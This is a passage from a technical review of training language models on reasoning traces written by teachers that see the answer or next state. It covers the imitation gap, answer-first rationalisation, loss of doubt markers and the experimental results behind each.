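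Both sides add up the loss on the same pair, in a different order. The unpredictability of the outcome depends on the app and on what the student can see, so no trace can reduce it. If the trace already names the next screen, the loss on the next state falls to zero, and the loss on the trace rises to compensate. A developer who tracked only the error on the next screen would see it fall almost to zero and might conclude that the student had learned to predict, even though the student has to write that trace itself in use.

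The identity doesn't account for the computation needed to reach an answer. Subtracting £8 from £38 involves no uncertainty, but a small model may still need to write out the steps to get it right, and a trace can help with that without leaking anything.

The loss can also depend more on an explanation's wording than on its substance. Phan and colleagues suggest this as a reason why TRICE beat training on human-written solutions to GSM8K, since encoding how someone phrases an argument takes far more bits than encoding the argument itself. The few words that give away an outcome may therefore add very little to the total loss.

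### The student can only average

For one basket and one tap, the teacher's traces vary with the next screen it saw. The student sees the same input every time, so it needs a single distribution to cover them all. The best it can do is

$$p^\star(r \mid s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q(r \mid s,a,s'),$$

which is the average of the teacher's traces, weighted by how often each outcome occurs. The average KL divergence from the teacher to this student is the conditional mutual information $I(r; s' \mid s,a)$. That is the amount a reader who already knew the state and the action would learn about the next state from the trace. Training can't remove it.

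Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved a similar averaging result for agents that copy a better-informed teacher, and called the resulting difference in behaviour the imitation gap. In one of their examples, an agent chooses among four doors. Opening the first earns 1 point but requires a code that the agent must learn by trial and error. Of the other three, one earns 2 points and two lose 2 points each, and the good door changes every time. The teacher knows which door is good and opens it. A student that copies the teacher picks among those three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average, although it could earn 1 point by learning the code.

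A world model should average, even though averaging is disastrous for that agent. If an app shows a confirmation screen half the time, a good predictor gives that screen a probability of one half. A world model's problems come from individual traces that commit to one outcome.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves the averaging result for on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. The teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher also sees a worked solution to the mathematics problem. The paper also proves that the averaged distribution is at least as uncertain as the teacher's distributions are on average.

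One experiment measured the teacher's advantage by cutting off Qwen3-1.7B's attempts partway and having the model continue them with and without the solution in view. When the original attempt had failed, the model reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. When the original attempt had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. About 70% of the usual training falls on attempts that never reach a correct answer, where the teacher relies most on the solution, which the student can't see.

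Hossain and colleagues then trained only on successful attempts. Students of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters gained 3.6, 3.8 and 3.2 points over the untrained model, compared with 3.1, 2.0 and 0.1 for the usual method. But the lead shrank to 0.1 points at 4 billion parameters and 1.0 at 8 billion in another comparison, where the usual method trained on more problems.

The researchers acknowledge that, in mathematics, a better student could work out what the teacher was shown. The larger model, with 4 billion parameters, did need the solution less. Its success rates on failed attempts were 67% with the solution and 50% without it.

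*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation, takes from robotics the practical rule that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from its own input. It cites a driving project in which one agent saw the exact layout of the scene and a second agent learned to imitate it using only a camera. This worked because the camera image showed what the first agent knew.

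### A tap with two outcomes

Suppose a tap leads to screen A 70% of the time and to screen B 30% of the time, and nothing the student can see tells the two cases apart. The unpredictability of the outcome is

$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 \approx 0.88 \text{ bits}.$$

Assume for simplicity that the teacher always uses the same wording for the same screen. The best possible student then pays these costs, in bits:

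| What the student learns to write first | Cost of the trace | Cost of the next screen | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| "Probably A, possibly B" | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| A look-ahead trace that is certain of A or of B | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |

A student trained on the look-ahead traces learns the right odds. In a thousand samples, about 700 traces will predict A and 300 will predict B, all with certainty. But no single trace contains any sign of uncertainty, and after writing one, the student gives the screen a probability close to 100%. The uncertainty is visible only in the probabilities at the point in the trace where the student commits to A or B, and few users will look there.

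A single sampled prediction is right $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time, whereas always choosing A would be right 70% of the time. Sampling the screen after the hedged trace would also give 58%. The difference is that after the hedged trace, a developer can take the most likely screen instead and get 70%.

Choosing the most likely word at each step doesn't reliably fix the look-ahead student. If traces for A open in three equally common ways, each opening has a probability of about 23%. If traces for B always open the same way, that opening has a probability of 30%, so the student always predicts B and is right only 30% of the time. Sampling several traces and taking a majority vote raises accuracy to about 63% with five samples, and accuracy approaches 70% with many, but each extra sample takes more compute.

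An agent that asks for only one prediction before acting has a bigger problem. If B is a screen confirming a purchase, a 30% chance of B matters a great deal, but most of the time the agent will read a trace that rules B out. In the mathematics experiments that Robert and Qader review, students seem to express less doubt after training.

### Screens that hide the relevant state

Real phones produce many such cases. In *The GUI Is Not the State*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 800 pairs of situations from real Android apps. Within a pair, the screen and the action are identical, but the next screens differ because of something that happened earlier. In one pair, the user either confirms or cancels moving a file, then returns to the same search box, and the search finds the file in only one case. Other pairs depend on the contents of the clipboard, the order of a queue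 or the time left on a timer.

If both histories are equally common and lead to clearly different screens, the unavoidable loss is 1 bit. Liu and colleagues point out that more data or a larger model can't remove this loss while the input stays the same. They tested gWorld 8B, without further training, on four kinds of input.

| What gWorld 8B received | Both predictions in a pair correct (%) | Single predictions correct (%) |
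| --- | --- | --- |
| Screen and action | 0 | 14.8 |
| The same, plus the raw history | 15.3 | 27.8 |
| The same, plus hidden state inferred from the history by a trained 2B model | 76.1 | 82.8 |
| The same, plus the true hidden state | 89.3 | 93.3 |

The zero follows from the design, because a model that gives the same output for the same input can't be right about both halves of a pair. It could still have got half of the single predictions right, but it got 14.8%, so it often predicted neither outcome. The raw history contained the missing facts but helped little, perhaps because gWorld was trained on single screens and never learned to use a history.

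Whether a look-ahead trace leaks therefore depends on the student's input. Suppose the next screen contains pasted text, and the teacher, given that screen, writes that this text will appear. The student could deduce this if its input included what the user copied earlier, but could only guess it from an empty editor.

Every pair in the benchmark involves hidden state by design, so the benchmark doesn't measure how common such cases are in ordinary use. In a separate test on 116 AndroidWorld tasks, a GPT-5.4 agent completed 58.6% of the tasks with Code2World's predictions and 60.6% when those predictions also used the inferred state.

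## Does writing towards a known answer harm the student?

The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question, so there is no equivalent of the undo strip. If training on answer-conditioned traces still makes a student worse, the cause must be how the teacher writes when it already knows the answer.

### One change to the prompt

In a controlled experiment from July 2026, Lee, Lee and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as both teacher and student. The model attempted each training problem twice with a prompt that contained only the problem, and twice with a prompt that also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that reaches it. The researchers used a program to discard every trace that ended at a wrong answer, and kept the 935 problems for which both prompts had produced a correct trace.

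They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the 935 blind traces and another on the 935 answer-conditioned traces, using the same recipe and giving both students the bare problem as input. The two sets of traces covered the same problems, and every trace ended at the right answer.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. The penalty is the blind student's score minus the answer-conditioned student's score. Lee and colleagues rounded the penalty separately from the scores, here and below.

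| Test | Trained on blind traces | Trained on answer-conditioned traces | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school problems) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| Minerva (university-level problems) | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| MATH-500, two hardest levels | 92.6 | 72.5 | 20.1 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before any of this training. Training on the blind traces left its score where it was, while training on the answer-conditioned traces made the model worse at math it could already do. The decline took only about 20 updates, which is one pass over 935 traces at 48 traces per update.

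The penalty mostly grows with difficulty. AIME has only 60 problems, so 27 points is about 16 problems, but the figure varied little across the three runs (26.7, 26.7 and 28.3). Minerva is an exception, with the lowest scores of all but a smaller penalty than MATH-500.

### What the teacher writes when it knows the answer

Here is an invented example. The problem asks how many two-digit numbers have digits that add up to 9, and the answer is 9. A blind trace might read:

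> If the tens digit is 1, the units digit must be 8. In general the units digit is 9 minus the tens digit. Each tens digit from 1 to 9 therefore gives exactly one number, which makes 9 numbers.

An answer-conditioned trace might read:

> The answer should be 9. The tens digit can be anything from 1 to 9, which gives 9 possibilities, so this fits.

Both pass the correctness filter, but the second leaves out the reason the count is right, which is that each tens digit allows only one units digit.

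Lee and colleagues measure this habit with the answer-first rate, the share of traces that state the final answer within the first 20% of the reasoning. It was about 26% for the blind traces and 47% for the answer-conditioned ones. The typical blind trace first stated the answer 59% of the way through, compared with 30% for the typical answer-conditioned trace.

A model that has been shown the answer sometimes cites it as the reason. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) asked a model to explain the correct labels for security alerts it had misclassified. The model often wrote something like "the answer is provided, and thus the correct answer is malicious." The paper then used a judge model to keep only explanations that read like independent analysis.

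The answer-conditioned traces were also about 5,800 characters shorter, which could have caused the damage instead. To test this, Lee and colleagues cut each blind trace to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart and trained another student on the shortened traces. That student scored 95.0% on MATH-500, practically the same as the student trained on the full blind traces.

The student trained on the shorter, answer-conditioned traces wrote longer ones when tested, averaging about 17,900 characters against 13,900 for the blind student. Some of its traces never ended, and it produced a complete response with a readable answer on 458 of the 500 MATH-500 problems, compared with 496 for the blind student.

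Failing to finish accounts for only part of the loss. In one run, the blind student solved 86 problems that the answer-conditioned student didn't, and the answer-conditioned student solved 8 that the blind student didn't, a net loss of 78. Among the problems that both students finished, the counts were 51 and 7, a net loss of 44. So a little over half of the loss comes from derivations that the answer-conditioned student finished but got wrong. The penalty was largest when Lee and colleagues cut responses off at about 8,000 tokens, but most of it remained at 32,000.

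### Is the early answer the cause?

An answer-first trace could be a sign of something else, such as an easy problem. To separate the two, Lee and colleagues split the 935 answer-conditioned traces into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that stated it late or never. They trained a student on each group. They also trained a student on the blind traces for each of the same two sets of problems, to catch any difference due to the problems themselves. These are the MATH-500 scores from one run:

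| Problems | Blind traces | Answer-conditioned traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 438 whose answer-conditioned trace states the answer early | 94.0 | 64.2 |
| The other 497 | 94.8 | 86.2 |

The difference-in-differences takes the gap between the two answer-conditioned students and subtracts the gap between the two blind ones:

$$(86.2 - 64.2) - (94.8 - 94.0) = 21.2 \text{ points}.$$

The gap averaged 16.9 points over three runs and ranged from about 12 to 21. The choice of problems made almost no difference, so the harm comes mainly from answer-conditioned traces that open with the answer. Traces that gave the answer late still lowered the student's score by 8.6 points, so filtering out the early ones would help but would not remove all the harm.

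Nearly half of the blind traces for the first group of problems also stated the answer early, and the student trained on them did fine, so an early answer isn't harmful in itself. A blind model that states the answer early has usually found a quick route to it or made a guess that it then checks. When the answer came from the prompt, the trace contains no such route, and the student learns to give an answer before it has any basis for one.

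Lee and colleagues then deleted the line where the answer first appeared from each of the 438 early-answer traces. The deleted line was typically 302 characters, or 1.4% of the trace. The student trained on the edited traces scored 88.8%, which recovers 24.6 of the 29.8 points lost. This was one run, and students trained on the unedited traces scored between 64.2% and 71.8% depending on the seed, so the true recovery may be a few points smaller, though still large for such a small edit.

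Training on answer-conditioned traces may harm the student by teaching it to guess an answer and then argue for it, a pattern the traces themselves seemed to follow. On MATH-500, the answer-conditioned student stated its answer early in 45% of its correct traces and 74% of its incorrect ones. This might also explain the unfinished responses, since a model trying to justify a wrong answer can go on for a long time. The student trained only on early-answer traces gave no usable answer on 15.4% of the problems, compared with 1.6% for the one trained on late-answer traces.

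### The instruction matters more than the answer

The answer-conditioned traces discussed so far all came from a prompt that asked for reasoning that reaches the given answer. Lee and colleagues also tried other prompts that included the answer. One told the model to derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end, which cut the MATH-500 penalty from 16.2 points to 4.3. Two neutral prompts showed the answer without asking the model to reason towards it, and reduced the penalty to 1.3 and 0.7 points.

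Those last two figures may be slightly too low. Lee and colleagues trained the neutral versions with a different memory-saving technique, and a blind student trained the same way scored 96.2%, about a point above the usual blind score. Even so, most of the harm disappears when the model isn't asked to work towards the answer. Oddly, telling the model to derive first gave worse results than not telling it to. Perhaps telling a model when to reveal the answer makes it focus more on the answer.

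### When a different model learns from the traces

In most of these experiments, Qwen3-8B learned from its own writing. Lee and colleagues also tested, on MATH-500, three teacher-student pairs in which the teacher was a separate model. Of their results, these are the most relevant to distillation.

| Teacher | Student | Student before training | After blind traces | After answer-conditioned traces | Penalty |
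| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | 92.6 | 85.7 | 78.9 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Qwen3-8B | 95.2 | 94.0 | 79.2 | 14.8 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | Qwen3-8B | 95.2 | 93.0 | 82.8 | 10.2 |

Only the first pair has a teacher much larger than its student, and its result is the least certain. The penalty was 16.8 points in one run, 4.0 in another and slightly below zero in the third. A developer would use neither set of traces, because training on the larger model's blind traces lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score by about 7 points compared with no training, and answer-conditioned traces lowered it by about 7 more.

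Training on its own answer-conditioned traces hurt Qwen3-1.7B much more, leaving it 29.8 points behind a copy trained on its own blind traces. Lee and colleagues infer from this that the harm depends on the teacher, because the 8B model's answer-first rate rises less than the 1.7B model's when the answer is provided. But training on the 8B model's traces lowered Qwen3-8B's own score by 16.2 points, so the student probably matters as well. The runs vary so much that the difference could also be noise.

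The results for the other two teachers, Nemotron and GLM, were steadier across runs. Both come from different developers than Qwen, yet their answer-conditioned traces seriously harmed Qwen3-8B's performance, so the effect isn't limited to a model learning from a distorted version of its own style. Trace length isn't the main cause either. When Lee and colleagues shortened GLM's blind traces to match its answer-conditioned ones, the student trained on them scored 90.9%, still about 8 points higher than with the answer-conditioned traces.

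These teachers are at most about a billion parameters larger than the student, and all are much weaker than a model like Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote gWorld's traces. A stronger teacher might solve the problem itself and use the given answer only as a check, or it might write a rationalisation so convincing that no filter would catch it. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely.

The harm varies between teachers. Lee and colleagues had eight models write traces both with the answer visible and without it (blind), then trained each model on its own traces. The penalty is how much lower a model scored after training on the answer-visible traces than on the blind ones. It was larger for models that stated the answer early more often when they could see it than when they couldn't, and its correlation with that increase was 0.96. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed no increase and had a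 penalty of 1.2 points, although blind training had already lowered its score by 12. Before training four of the models, Lee and colleagues used the increase to predict their penalties. The prediction was off by 0.2 points for Nemotron and 5.4 for Qwen3-1.7B.

A developer could therefore screen a teacher before training anything, by comparing a small sample of its traces. The estimate is rough, though, because it comes from only eight models, and the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.79 to 0.99. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, because both of its trained versions broke down and scored under 5%. That model had the largest rise, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds for rises that large.

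*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) provides related evidence from on-policy distillation, in an experiment that secretly replaced the correct answer in the teacher's prompt with a wrong one. Teachers shown an answer ended at the wrong one four to five times as often as teachers given a learned prompt instead. In mathematics, students of the teachers shown an answer gained only 0.3 points, compared with 8.1 for students of the others. Those teachers barely helped their students, but they did not cause the outright damage that Lee and colleagues saw.

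### Code and multiple choice

For code, the known answer is a working reference solution. Qwen3-8B wrote solutions to short Python tasks with and without seeing the reference, and Lee and colleagues kept 379 tasks where both versions passed all the tests. When the model could see the reference, 92% of its reasoning traces copied a fragment of it word for word, and 13% did so in the first fifth of the reasoning. Of the traces written without the reference, 12% contained such a fragment by coincidence.

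On MBPP+, a set of similar tasks, Qwen3-8B solved 68.3% after training on the blind traces and 58.8% after training on the others. The penalty ranged from 5.3 to 11.9 points across the three runs. Shortening the blind traces again made no difference. On a second test, HumanEval+, the penalty was 9.2 points, but the margin of error was wide enough that chance could explain it.

*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) reports that students learned coding better from traces written with the answer in view, in the style of the student's own model family, than from a stronger teacher's original reasoning. The results come from single runs, and the paper promotes a service that offers such traces.

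Lee and colleagues found no penalty from answer-conditioning on multiple-choice tests. Training on blind mathematics traces gave scores of 54.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 37.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Training on answer-conditioned traces gave 54.0% and 40.2%. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues argue that these tests need little derivation, so they don't reveal damage to a student's ability to derive. That is plausible for MMLU but less so for GPQA Diamond, where many questions take several steps. The students trained only on mathematics, so the result doesn't cover answer-conditioned explanations of multiple-choice questions.

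Predicting the effect of a tap also usually takes little derivation, so a look-ahead trace that names the next screen in its first sentence may do less harm than a mathematics trace that opens with the answer. This is only a guess, because Lee and colleagues did not test transitions.

### When the teacher can't solve the problem blind

By design, each of the 935 problems had a correct blind trace, so none needed a hint. Developers more often use hints when blind attempts fail, as in STaR. In those cases, the alternative to an answer-conditioned trace is no trace.

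Lee and colleagues also combined Qwen3-8B's correct blind traces with answer-conditioned traces for the problems it had failed. The answer-conditioned traces made up 46% of the new training set. The student scored 91.2% on MATH-500, against 95.2% with the blind traces alone. If the harm were proportional to the share of answer-conditioned traces, the loss would have been about 7 points instead of 4.0, so the additional problems may have helped. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the loss was 1.5 points. That model improved from 79.6% to 90.7% with the answer-conditioned traces included, so a developer who never ran the blind comparison would have seen only the improvement.

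The closest thing to an outside replication had mixed results. In *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems*, Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own traces, keeping only those with correct answers. Every training set included the problems the model solved on its first attempt, and the researchers varied what they added for the problems it failed. They used two problem collections, OpenMathInstruct-2 and DeepMath-103K. The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems that each student solved at least once in 33 attempts.

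| Added for each failed problem | OpenMathInstruct-2 | DeepMath-103K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 87.7 | 87.2 |
| Eight blind attempts | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| One attempt with the answer in view | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| Eight attempts with the answer in view | 84.2 | 84.7 |
| Up to eight attempts with the answer in view for one step | 88.0 | 87.9 |

Training on one hinted trace per problem did the student no clear harm, but training on eight did, although the student still beat the untrained model's 82.2%. On the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the student trained on eight hinted traces per problem also scored about 4 points below the one trained on eight blind traces, but on those from 2022 and 2023 the result depended on the collection. The training sets differ in size, and there was one run of each. The scoring also counts a problem as solved if any of 33 attempts succeeds, which could hide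 a fall in ordinary accuracy, where Lee and colleagues found the damage.

The last row is Aichberger and colleagues' own method. The model goes back to an uncertain step in a failed attempt and writes a different step, with the answer as a hint. It then has to reach the answer without the hint, so the hint can steer only that one step. This method came first in five of the six comparisons that included AIME, usually by small margins.

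Zhang and colleagues report much clearer gains from hints in HEAL, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher and smaller models as students. The teacher was given the answer for about 39% of the training traces, all on problems it had mostly failed. For the hardest problems, the researchers cut a failed attempt just before the largest jump in the teacher's uncertainty within the first third, then had the teacher continue from there with the answer provided. Qwen2.5-14B averaged 58.9% over five tests after training on the full set, compared with 51.1% after training on traces from the same number of teacher attempts made without the answer.

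A good part of that gain came from a filter. It detects steps that are surprising in themselves but after which the teacher gives the answer a very high probability, as when a trace suddenly states a result. Zhang and colleagues dropped the 20% of answer-conditioned traces with the worst such step. Without the filter, the average fell to about 54.2%. That is still above the blind result, but the student was also trained in stages from easy to hard, which by itself improved results somewhat. A rival method that staged its training reached 51.7%.

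They also had GPT-5.4 check 30 traces of each type for invalid reasoning or reliance on the given answer. It flagged 1 blind trace, 5 traces written with the answer in view from the start, and 8 repaired attempts. After filtering, the last two counts fell to 2 and 3. The samples are small, but they suggest that most of the hinted traces were sound even before filtering, at least as judged by a model. Lee and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on that, since a single line can cause most of the harm.

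The students' starting points probably explain some of the disagreement. Qwen3-8B already scored near the top of MATH-500 and had little to gain from extra problems. Qwen2.5-14B averaged 40.6% before training, so it had a lot to learn from hard problems even if some of the explanations were poor.

Reinforcement learning is a more extreme case. It rewards a model for answering correctly, so a model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from. In *ExPO*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-3B explain the correct answers to its training problems and added imitation of these explanations to the usual rewards. On the hardest level of the MATH test, the model then solved 23% of the problems within four attempts, compared with 2% with rewards alone and 12% when it imitated expert solutions. On the easiest level, the figures were 96% with its own explanations, 91% with rewards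 alone and 95% with expert solutions. Zhou and colleagues think the model's explanations worked better than the expert solutions because they were closer to what it would have written anyway. The model also kept attempting problems without seeing the answers, which may have corrected bad habits that imitation alone would leave in place.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, go further and argue that seeing the answer should improve reasoning on average. They define the usefulness $u(r)$ of a trace as the probability that the model gives the correct answer after writing it. If $\mu$ is the average usefulness of the model's blind traces, then traces drawn from the true posterior, given the correct answer $y$, have an average usefulness of

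$$\mathbb{E}[u(r) \mid x, y] = \mu + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{\mu},$$

where the variance is taken over the blind traces. This is never lower than $\mu$, and the relative gain is greatest when good traces are rare.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues, because it applies to the true posterior, which a prompted model doesn't reliably follow. Under this definition of usefulness, a trace that starts with the answer and derives nothing is also almost perfectly useful, because the model only has to repeat the answer.

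Lin and colleagues' training method addresses part of this problem. It rewards traces written with the answer in view only when they are more useful than those the model writes without it, and it uses a KL penalty to make the two kinds of trace more alike. The model also practises answering from the question alone. After training on general questions, Qwen3-1.7B scored 40.9% on GPQA Diamond, against 35.4% for the best ordinary reinforcement learning method they tried. After training on mathematics, its lead on mathematics tests was only about a point. When Lin and colleagues removed the question-only practice, the results got worse, especially in mathematics.

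## What happens to search and doubt in these traces?

The most harmful traces in Lee and colleagues' experiment stated the answer before deriving it. But even a complete, correct derivation can leave out the search a solver goes through if the teacher already knows the answer. Traces written without seeing the answer often include failed guesses, checks, backtracking and expressions of doubt.

Here is an invented pair of traces. The question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 99 are multiples of 4 or 6. A blind trace might read:

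> There are 24 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, so maybe 40. Wait, 12 is in both lists, so that counts some numbers twice. Perhaps I should subtract the multiples of 24, since 4 × 6 = 24. But 12 isn't a multiple of 24. The numbers in both lists are the multiples of 12, and there are 8 of them. That makes 24 + 16 − 8 = 32.

A teacher that has seen a worked solution might write:

> There are 24 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6. The 8 multiples of 12 are in both lists, so the total is 24 + 16 − 8 = 32.

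Only the first trace shows how to recover from a mistake, and a small model facing a new problem will sometimes make one like "so maybe 40". Most people would rather read the second trace because it is shorter and has no mistakes, but a student trained on traces like it learns to build on every step as if it were right. That works for a teacher that has the solution but not for the student, which is another case of the imitation gap.

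### How much doubt disappears

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this loss by counting ten uncertainty markers: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". To choose them, they had GPT-5 pick out expressions of doubt in 9,600 mathematics traces from eight models. The ten words cover 75% to 93% of the most common expressions, depending on the model family. Counting words is a crude measure of doubt, since "check" can also appear in a confident sentence.

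DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B then answered 100 problems with four levels of help. It had solved each one in one to four of eight earlier attempts.

| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct (%) | Average length (tokens) | Markers per response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A correct solution without the reasoning that led to it | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response the model wrote earlier with the full solution in view | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
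| The full solution, reasoning included | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The rate of markers fell from about 14 per thousand tokens with no help to under 5 with the full solution, so shorter responses don't fully explain why there were fewer of them. The model's uncertainty about its next token also fell, by about 43%.

The second row matters most for hindsight rationalisation. Giving the model a short solution more than doubled its accuracy, but its responses stayed almost as long and as full of doubt. Most of the doubt disappeared only when the model was given complete reasoning to follow. A teacher explaining a known outcome usually gets no such reasoning, so the fall from 13,054 tokens to 1,873 probably overstates how much its traces would shorten.

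### Does the student need the doubt?

Kim and colleagues next fine-tuned the same 7B model on 800 correct responses from each of the two extremes, blind and solution-guided. The blind responses averaged about 12,000 tokens and the solution-guided ones about 2,000. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four sets of competition problems.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
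| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| 800 blind responses | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| 800 solution-guided responses | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

The solution-guided responses clearly caused the harm, because fine-tuning on the model's own blind responses changed little. But this comparison can't show that the difference in doubt was the reason, because the two sets also differ in length and probably in how many steps they spell out. Any of these differences could have harmed the student.

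The same pattern appeared in on-policy distillation when the teacher was a copy of the model that had been shown the full solution. Relative to their starting values, AIME 2024 scores fell by about 41% for the 7B model, 46% for Qwen3-1.7B and 12% for Qwen3-8B. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers, raised the 7B model's score slightly and made it express more doubt.

One AIME problem shows how a student can go wrong after such training. The task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two row numbers add up to 999 and the three column numbers add up to 99. The distilled student worked out that the top row's digits must add up to 8 and that each column's digits must add up to 9. It then counted ten options per column, ignored the condition on the top row and answered 1,000. The student trained with GRPO applied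 both conditions, tested several grids and got the correct answer, 45. Kim and colleagues picked this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

A more direct test of doubt penalised the ten markers during GRPO training, lowering the reward signal at each marker's position even in a correct solution. Responses still became shorter and scores fell, though less than under distillation. Hindsight couldn't have caused this, because no teacher saw any solution.

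This is the best evidence that losing these words can itself cause harm, but penalising any common words in correct solutions might disrupt training. A run that penalised ten equally common neutral words would show how much of the damage came from that disruption. Kim and colleagues suggest that the effect was milder because a list of ten words misses other ways of expressing doubt. It's also possible that lost doubt explains only part of the harm.

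### Removing doubt without showing the answer

The same group took another approach in a companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026). They told five models to solve problems without expressing uncertainty or doubt, kept 800 correct traces from each, and trained each model on its own traces. The table gives the percentage of AIME 2024 problems solved.

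| Model | Before | After training on traces without doubt | Drop in problems solved (of 30) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3 | 6.7 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7 | 10.0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 50.0 | 30.0 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 80.0 | 43.3 | 11 |

The models never saw an answer, so this experiment separates the effect of a confident style from that of hindsight, which the fine-tuning on solution-guided responses could not do. Chance could easily explain a drop of two problems but is unlikely to explain a drop of eleven. The instruction to proceed directly may have removed checks and intermediate steps as well as doubt. Keeping only correct traces would also favour problems that the model can solve without hesitating.

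Adding doubt can also help a model recover from a mistake. The researchers cut off failed attempts by two Qwen3 base models at various points and inserted a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" before letting the model continue. Around 15% of the attempts then led to a correct answer, although the sentence didn't indicate where the mistake was. When they cut off an attempt 90% of the way through and added nothing, the model almost never recovered.

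Most doubts are unnecessary, however. When four reasoning models began correcting themselves without any visible error, the attempt had gone wrong only about 24% of the time. A teacher that leaves out all its doubts therefore removes a lot of unnecessary text, along with the few doubts that would have prevented a wrong answer.

Other evidence suggests that correction words such as "wait" and "check" are not solely to blame. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) removed or reduced the training pressure on these words while distilling from a teacher that saw the solution. The student's accuracy didn't improve, as it should have if that pressure were holding it back, and it used the words about as often as before. Distillation was already helping the student, Qwen3-1.7B, in this setup, so the result is weaker evidence about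 cases where distillation does damage.

### Thinking less near the teacher

In *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that a teacher shown the solution mainly changes how long the student thinks. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each as its own teacher, and turned off the models' built-in thinking mode.

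When they trained Qwen3-1.7B to match the teacher, its average response shrank from 3,900 tokens to 2,500 and its AIME 2024 score fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%. The larger models followed the same trend. They then trained the students to move away from the teacher. If $p(v)$ is the student's probability for a token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the teacher's, the new target is

$$r(v) \;\propto\; p(v)\left(\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\right)^{n}.$$

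This raises the probability of tokens that the student rates as more likely than the teacher does, such as "wait", and $n$ controls the strength of the effect. At their best points in training, the three models scored 41.0%, 67.1% and 73.8% on AIME 2024, up from 14.4%, 23.1% and 27.1%. With $n = 1$, the models kept generating reasoning until they reached the 32,000-token limit, and accuracy fell to zero within 60 training steps.

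These gains look less surprising given the models' ordinary scores with thinking mode on, which Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) measured at 50.2%, 72.7% and 75.8% in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*. Moving away from the teacher seems to have restored an ability the models already had.

He, Li and colleagues got similar gains when the teacher saw the solution to a different problem. When relevant and irrelevant solutions both noticeably changed the teacher's probability for a token, they changed it in the same direction more than 91% of the time. A finished solution in the prompt apparently makes a model write in the style of a finished solution, whatever problem it solves.

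The paper's title is still too strong, because the content matters somewhat. Zhang, Chow and colleagues found that students scored about two points lower when the teacher saw a solution to another problem instead of the right one, though they ran each comparison only once. Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, separate style from content by pulling the student towards a teacher that sees a correct solution and away from one that sees an incorrect solution. The style changes the two teachers share largely cancel, and the remainder reflects correctness more directly.

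He, Li and colleagues found that showing the teacher a worked solution cut the typical probability of "wait" to about 35% of its usual value. Showing it a bare answer that matched the student's own cut the probability only to about 71%, and made the teacher slightly more likely to stop writing. The outcome shown to a teacher in hindsight rationalisation is more like a bare answer, so these experiments with full solutions may again overstate the loss of doubt.

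### When the teacher is stronger than the student

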